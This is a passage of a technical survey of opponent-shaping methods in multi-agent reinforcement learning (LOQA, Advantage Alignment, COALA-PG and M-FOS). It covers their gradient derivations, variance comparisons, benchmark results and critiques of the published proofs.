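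LOQA (Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness), the method of Aghajohari and colleagues, assumes that the opponent picks actions by a softmax over its *action values* $Q^2(s,b)$, the returns it can expect from each action $b$ in state $s$:

$$\hat\pi^2(b\mid s) = \frac{\exp Q^2(s,b)}{\sum_{b'}\exp Q^2(s,b')}$$

The opponent's values depend on how the shaper will reply, so the modelled policy $\hat\pi^2$ depends on $\theta^1$. The shaper's update therefore gains a second term:

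$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t \mathrm{Adv}^1_t\,\Big(\nabla_1\log\pi^1(a^1_t\mid s_t) + \nabla_1\log\hat\pi^2(a^2_t\mid s_t)\Big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_1 Q^2(s,b)$ replaces the mixed derivative. It measures how a change in the shaper's policy affects the opponent's expected return from action $b$. LOQA needs only this first derivative because it omits the opponent's learning step and assumes that the opponent's behaviour depends directly on its action values.

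In the two-round game, opening with cooperation is worth $-5+2p$ to the opponent, and opening with defection is worth $-4$. Only the value of cooperation depends on the shaper's parameter, and at $p=½$ it rises by 0.5 per unit of that parameter. The modelled opponent cooperates half the time, and the shaper gains 1.5 points when the opponent cooperates, so the shaping term is 1.5 × ¼ × 0.5 = 0.1875. LOLA's shaping term in the same game is $0.047\eta$, so LOQA's opponent responds as strongly as a LOLA opponent with a step size of $\eta = 4$.

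As a further approximation, the practical version uses the rest of the trajectory to estimate the value of the action the opponent took, and treats the values of all other actions as constants. This multiplies the gradient by $1-\hat\pi^2(a^2_t\mid s_t)$, which halves the shaping term in the two-round game.

Noise remains a problem even with first derivatives, which is why LOQA uses Loaded DiCE to estimate $\nabla_1Q^2$. A first derivative of the original Loaded DiCE formula doesn't depend on the discount $\lambda$, so any saving should come from using advantages in place of raw returns. (The pseudocode for LOQA defines one of the running sums differently, and there the discount would matter. This may be a misprint.)

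LOQA's simplicity depends on the softmax assumption, and Aghajohari and colleagues say that the method can't shape opponents that don't fit this assumption. LOQA also requires discrete actions. The shaper needs the opponent's action values or its own estimate of them, and it can learn that estimate only if it sees the opponent's rewards.

On the 3×3 Coin Game, LOQA agents averaged 0.3 points per step with each other, compared with 0.35 for unconditional cooperators. Against an opponent that always defects, they scored −0.05, about the same as POLA-DiCE's −0.03. The main difference was training time. On one A100 GPU, LOQA took two hours and POLA-DiCE took eight, although an appendix gives only 15 minutes for LOQA's Coin Game runs. On larger grids, LOQA also reached the easier thresholds at least ten times faster.

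### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced LOQA's shaping term to a product of advantages. They keep the softmax assumption but drop the denominator. On average this costs nothing, because the denominator is the same for every action and the shaper's advantages average zero in each state. Writing $\nabla_1Q^2$ as a policy gradient then leads to

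$$\beta\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t+1}\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}\,\mathrm{Adv}^1_k\Big)\,\mathrm{Adv}^2_t\;\nabla_1\log\pi^1(a^1_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

The inner sum is positive when recent play has gone better than expected for the shaper. $\mathrm{Adv}^2_t$ is positive when the current round is going better than expected for the opponent, which depends partly on the shaper's current action. The score turns their product into a change in the shaper's policy, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the opponent is assumed to follow its values. The signs give a rule much like tit-for-tat:

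| Recent play, for the shaper | Current action helps the opponent | Current action hurts the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | Make it more likely | Make it less likely |
| Worse than expected | Make it less likely | Make it more likely |

The whole term can be folded into the shaper's own advantage:

$$\mathrm{Adv}^*_t = \mathrm{Adv}^1_t + \beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}\,\mathrm{Adv}^1_k\Big)\mathrm{Adv}^2_t$$

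An ordinary PPO implementation can use $\mathrm{Adv}^*_t$ without a simulated opponent or MagicBox, but it needs a critic for the opponent's returns.

#### How it compares with the products of scores

Advantage Alignment looks very different from DiCE, but much of its formula is already inside LOLA's shaping term. LOLA multiplies the mixed derivative by $v=\nabla_2V^1$. In the Loaded DiCE estimate, the part that captures the shaper's replies to earlier moves becomes

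$$\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathrm{Adv}^2_t\;g_t\,\Big(\sum_{k<t}h_k^{\top}v\Big)$$

where $g_t$ is the shaper's score and $h_k$ the opponent's. If the opponent has one logistic parameter per state, the policy-gradient formula for $v$ gives

$$h_k^{\top}v = d(s_k)\,q_k(1-q_k)\,\mathrm{Adv}^1_k$$

Here $d(s_k)$ is the expected discounted number of visits to $s_k$, $q_k$ is the opponent's probability of cooperating there, and the advantage is averaged over the shaper's own simultaneous move. So both methods multiply the opponent's current advantage by the shaper's past advantages. LOLA weights each past advantage by how much one gradient step would change the opponent in that state. Advantage Alignment replaces this weight with a fixed discount, so it doesn't need the opponent's scores or parameters.

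It also leaves out two products in the Loaded DiCE estimate. One pairs the players' simultaneous moves. The other pairs the shaper's earlier moves with the opponent's current move, and captures how the shaper affects which situations the opponent learns from.

Duque and colleagues state a theorem that LOLA is a form of Advantage Alignment, but the proof has two faults. It expands $(\nabla_1\nabla_2V^1)\,\nabla_2V^2$, which is part of the LookAhead rule but is omitted from the 2017 LOLA rule. It also rearranges the product of the two score sums incorrectly, so in a two-round game the product of the two second-round scores is lost. The comparison above uses LOLA's actual shaping term, for which the connection does hold for replies to earlier moves.

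#### How much noise it removes

The factor $\gamma^{t-k}$ in the published formula deserves attention, because it doesn't follow from the softmax assumption. Multiplying out the terms gives every pair of rounds the weight $\gamma^t$, however far apart they are. The extra factor reduces the influence of older rounds, much as $\lambda$ does in Loaded DiCE. (The program that Duque and colleagues actually ran uses neither version. It divides the plain sum of past advantages by $t+1$, which they found worked better.)

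The cut-down prisoner's dilemma shows how much this discount matters. The table repeats two of the earlier Loaded DiCE estimates for the shaper's reply to cooperation and adds those for Advantage Alignment, calculated at the same settings with $\beta=1$:

| Estimate | Average | Standard deviation, one episode | Episodes for a standard error of half the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed derivative, Loaded DiCE, $\lambda=1$ | 3.0 | 13.7 | 84 |
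| Mixed derivative, Loaded DiCE, $\lambda=0.9$ | 2.7 | 4.2 | 10 |
| Advantage Alignment without the extra discount | 6.0 | 24.2 | 65 |
| Advantage Alignment as published | 5.5 | 11.6 | 18 |

Without the extra discount, Advantage Alignment needs nearly as many episodes as estimating the second derivative does. In this game, then, most of the reduction comes from discounting older rounds, which a DiCE-based shaper can also do, rather than from removing the second derivative. The table omits a further source of noise in LOLA, which must also estimate $v$.

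#### Results

In a prisoner's dilemma with full history, Advantage Alignment agents learned something close to tit-for-tat across 10 seeds. Duque and colleagues also played them against LOQA, POLA-DiCE and other agents on the 3×3 Coin Game. The Advantage Alignment agents did about as well as LOQA. They cooperated with each other without letting a constant defector exploit them, and they trained in 30 minutes on an A100.

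The hardest test was Commons Harvest Open, where seven agents each see part of a shared orchard as raw pixels. Apples grow back only if others remain nearby, so greedy picking destroys the supply. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a trained exploiter scores 1, the best of 10 Advantage Alignment runs averaged 1.63 and no baseline exceeded 0.94. The baselines did not include LOLA-DiCE or POLA-DiCE, so the result shows that Advantage Alignment can work at this scale, but not that methods using second derivatives would fail.

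Duque and colleagues also prove that the alignment term vanishes at an equilibrium, because every action that a player uses there has zero advantage. Once agents have reached either cooperation or mutual defection, the term does not push them out of it, so they need some remaining randomness to escape mutual defection.

### Climate investment and language models

The largest economic application so far is *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, from February 2026. It uses InvestESG, a simulation in which five companies and three investors make decisions over 100 years. Companies can spend capital to reduce climate risk, which benefits everyone. With the default settings, even very strong incentives barely changed agents' behavior, so the researchers made mitigation 70 times more effective to create a real social dilemma.

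Advantage Alignment agents ended with more total wealth than PPO agents, including PPO agents with a reward for climate-friendly investment. The Advantage Alignment agents spent less on mitigation but reached the same final climate risk, mainly by investing when risk was rising. In a separate test with up to ten agents, they kept total wealth high, while PPO agents trained on the sum of everyone's rewards did poorly with more than four agents. Each run took about four hours on one L40S GPU.

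The experiment has no other opponent-shaping method as a baseline. The paper leaves out LOLA because it needs higher derivatives and had done poorly on simpler games, and LOQA because it can't handle continuous actions. Advantage Alignment agents in the same role also shared parameters, while PPO agents did not. The researchers say that sharing helped Advantage Alignment and hurt PPO.

The paper offers an alternative explanation for the cooperation. While agents improve, their critics lag behind and underestimate returns, so estimated advantages are positive on average. If the shaper's past advantages have a positive average $b$, the formula adds $\beta\gamma b$ times the other agents' advantages to the shaper's own. This amounts to sharing rewards, and it encourages cooperation whether or not anyone reciprocates. The effect fades as the critics catch up. It can't be the whole explanation,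 since agents trained on fully shared rewards did worse in the larger games, but this early effect could help agents avoid defection.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses Advantage Alignment to train language models that cooperate but resist exploitation. The update needs the log-probabilities of the model's own actions, which reinforcement-learning software for language models already computes, and doesn't require recording an opponent's learning steps.

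### Learning-aware policy gradients

LOQA and Advantage Alignment replace the opponent's learning with an assumption about its behaviour, whereas COALA-PG, by Meulemans and colleagues, lets the opponent learn and treats the whole process as one long trajectory. The shaper plays $N$ games in parallel against a naive learner, the learner updates, and this repeats for $M$ episodes. The shaper keeps one policy throughout, usually a recurrent network that retains information from all the earlier episodes.

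The opponent's updates are then just part of the environment, and an ordinary policy gradient can estimate the shaper's influence on them. The gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{l}\nabla_1\log\pi^1(a^n_l\mid h^n_l)\;\frac1N\Big(R^n_{\text{now}} + \sum_{n'=1}^{N}R^{n'}_{\text{later}}\Big)\right]$$

where $h^n_l$ is the shaper's history in game $n$, $R^n_{\text{now}}$ is its remaining reward in the current episode of that game, and $R^{n'}_{\text{later}}$ is its reward in all later episodes of game $n'$. An action affects the current episode only in its own game. But it also enters the batch from which the opponent learns, so it affects later episodes in all $N$ games.

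These methods replace the mixed derivative with the correlation between the shaper's actions and its returns after the opponent's updates. The shaper doesn't need the opponent's parameters, rewards or learning rule, and the gradient is unbiased even when the opponent learns from small batches. But the designer must be able to restart learning opponents repeatedly, and the learned policy can be relied on only against opponents like those used in training.

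Credit assignment is also much harder, because the shaper must detect each action's small effect on the opponent from the rewards of many later episodes. The earlier comparison of score terms showed that such an estimate can be noisier than DiCE's. Meulemans and colleagues reduce the noise with learned value functions and a lot of data. Their settings for the prisoner's dilemma imply 40,960 ten-round episodes per update (128 sampled opponents, 16 parallel games per opponent and 20 episodes per game).

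COALA-PG agents learned to extort naive learners in this game, pushing them to cooperate on unfair terms. The COALA-PG agents also learned to cooperate with each other when three-quarters of their opponents were naive learners and the rest were COALA-PG agents, but they defected when there were no naive learners. In CleanUp-lite, a 5×4 grid game where two players must clean a river for apples to grow, COALA-PG agents earned more than earlier model-free methods and divided the cleaning more fairly.

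*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, the best known of those earlier methods. M-FOS treats each episode as one move in a larger game, where a "meta-policy" takes both players' current policies as input and chooses the shaper's next one. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) notes that past trajectories can replace the policies as input when they contain enough information. Any general-purpose optimiser, such as PPO or a genetic algorithm, can train the meta-policy, and it can plan over 100 opponent updates instead of a few. M-FOS succeeded in matrix-game experiments, but these used exact values and so did not test the effect of sampling noise. According to Meulemans and colleagues, the sampled version gives the current episode $N$ times too much weight relative to later ones, which drowns out the shaping signal. In their sampled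 prisoner's dilemma, groups trained with the M-FOS rule all defected.

### Other explanations for the wins over LOLA

The new methods change more than the variance of an estimate. The assumed response of the opponent changes too, and this can matter even with exact derivatives. Take the two-round game again, with the shaper rewarding cooperation half the time, but suppose the opponent opens with cooperation only 1% of the time. LOLA's shaping term contains the factor $q(1-q)$ twice, so it is about 640 times smaller than at $q=½$. Advantage Alignment's contains it once and is only 25 times smaller. A shaper that uses Advantage Alignment thus keeps far more of its incentive to reciprocate with an opponent that nearly always defects. (By the softmax assumption such an opponent shouldn't exist here, since both opening moves are worth the same to it. The wrong assumption happens to help.)

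LOQA and Advantage Alignment also model the opponent by its behaviour and values, so they avoid LOLA's dependence on how the opponent's policy is parameterised. They still take ordinary gradient steps on the shaper's own network, so the shaper's parameterisation can still affect its updates.

In the Coin Game, LOQA agents also train against past versions of themselves, drawn from a store of up to 10,000, which exposes them to more varied opponents. The published POLA-DiCE method has no such store. Aghajohari and colleagues found that removing either the store or self-play made LOQA agents less cooperative with each other or easier to exploit, though neither was essential.

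LOLA-DiCE does not always fail with recurrent networks. Meulemans and colleagues found that, with the same kind of network as COALA-PG, its sampled version behaved much like the exact one in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. They also found that even with exact derivatives, pairs of LOLA agents cooperated when they looked a few steps ahead but earned little when they looked 20 steps ahead. By then, each agent was shaping an imagined naive learner that no longer resembled its real opponent, and the agents tried to extort each other. Adding back some of the ordinary gradient against the opponent's current policy improved their rewards.

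A fairer test of whether lower noise explains the newer methods' advantage would run LOQA and Advantage Alignment with exact values in the low-reward prisoner's dilemma where LOLA with a neural network mostly defected even with exact derivatives. If the newer methods cooperated there, their advantage would have to come from their model of the opponent, because neither they nor LOLA would have any sampling noise.
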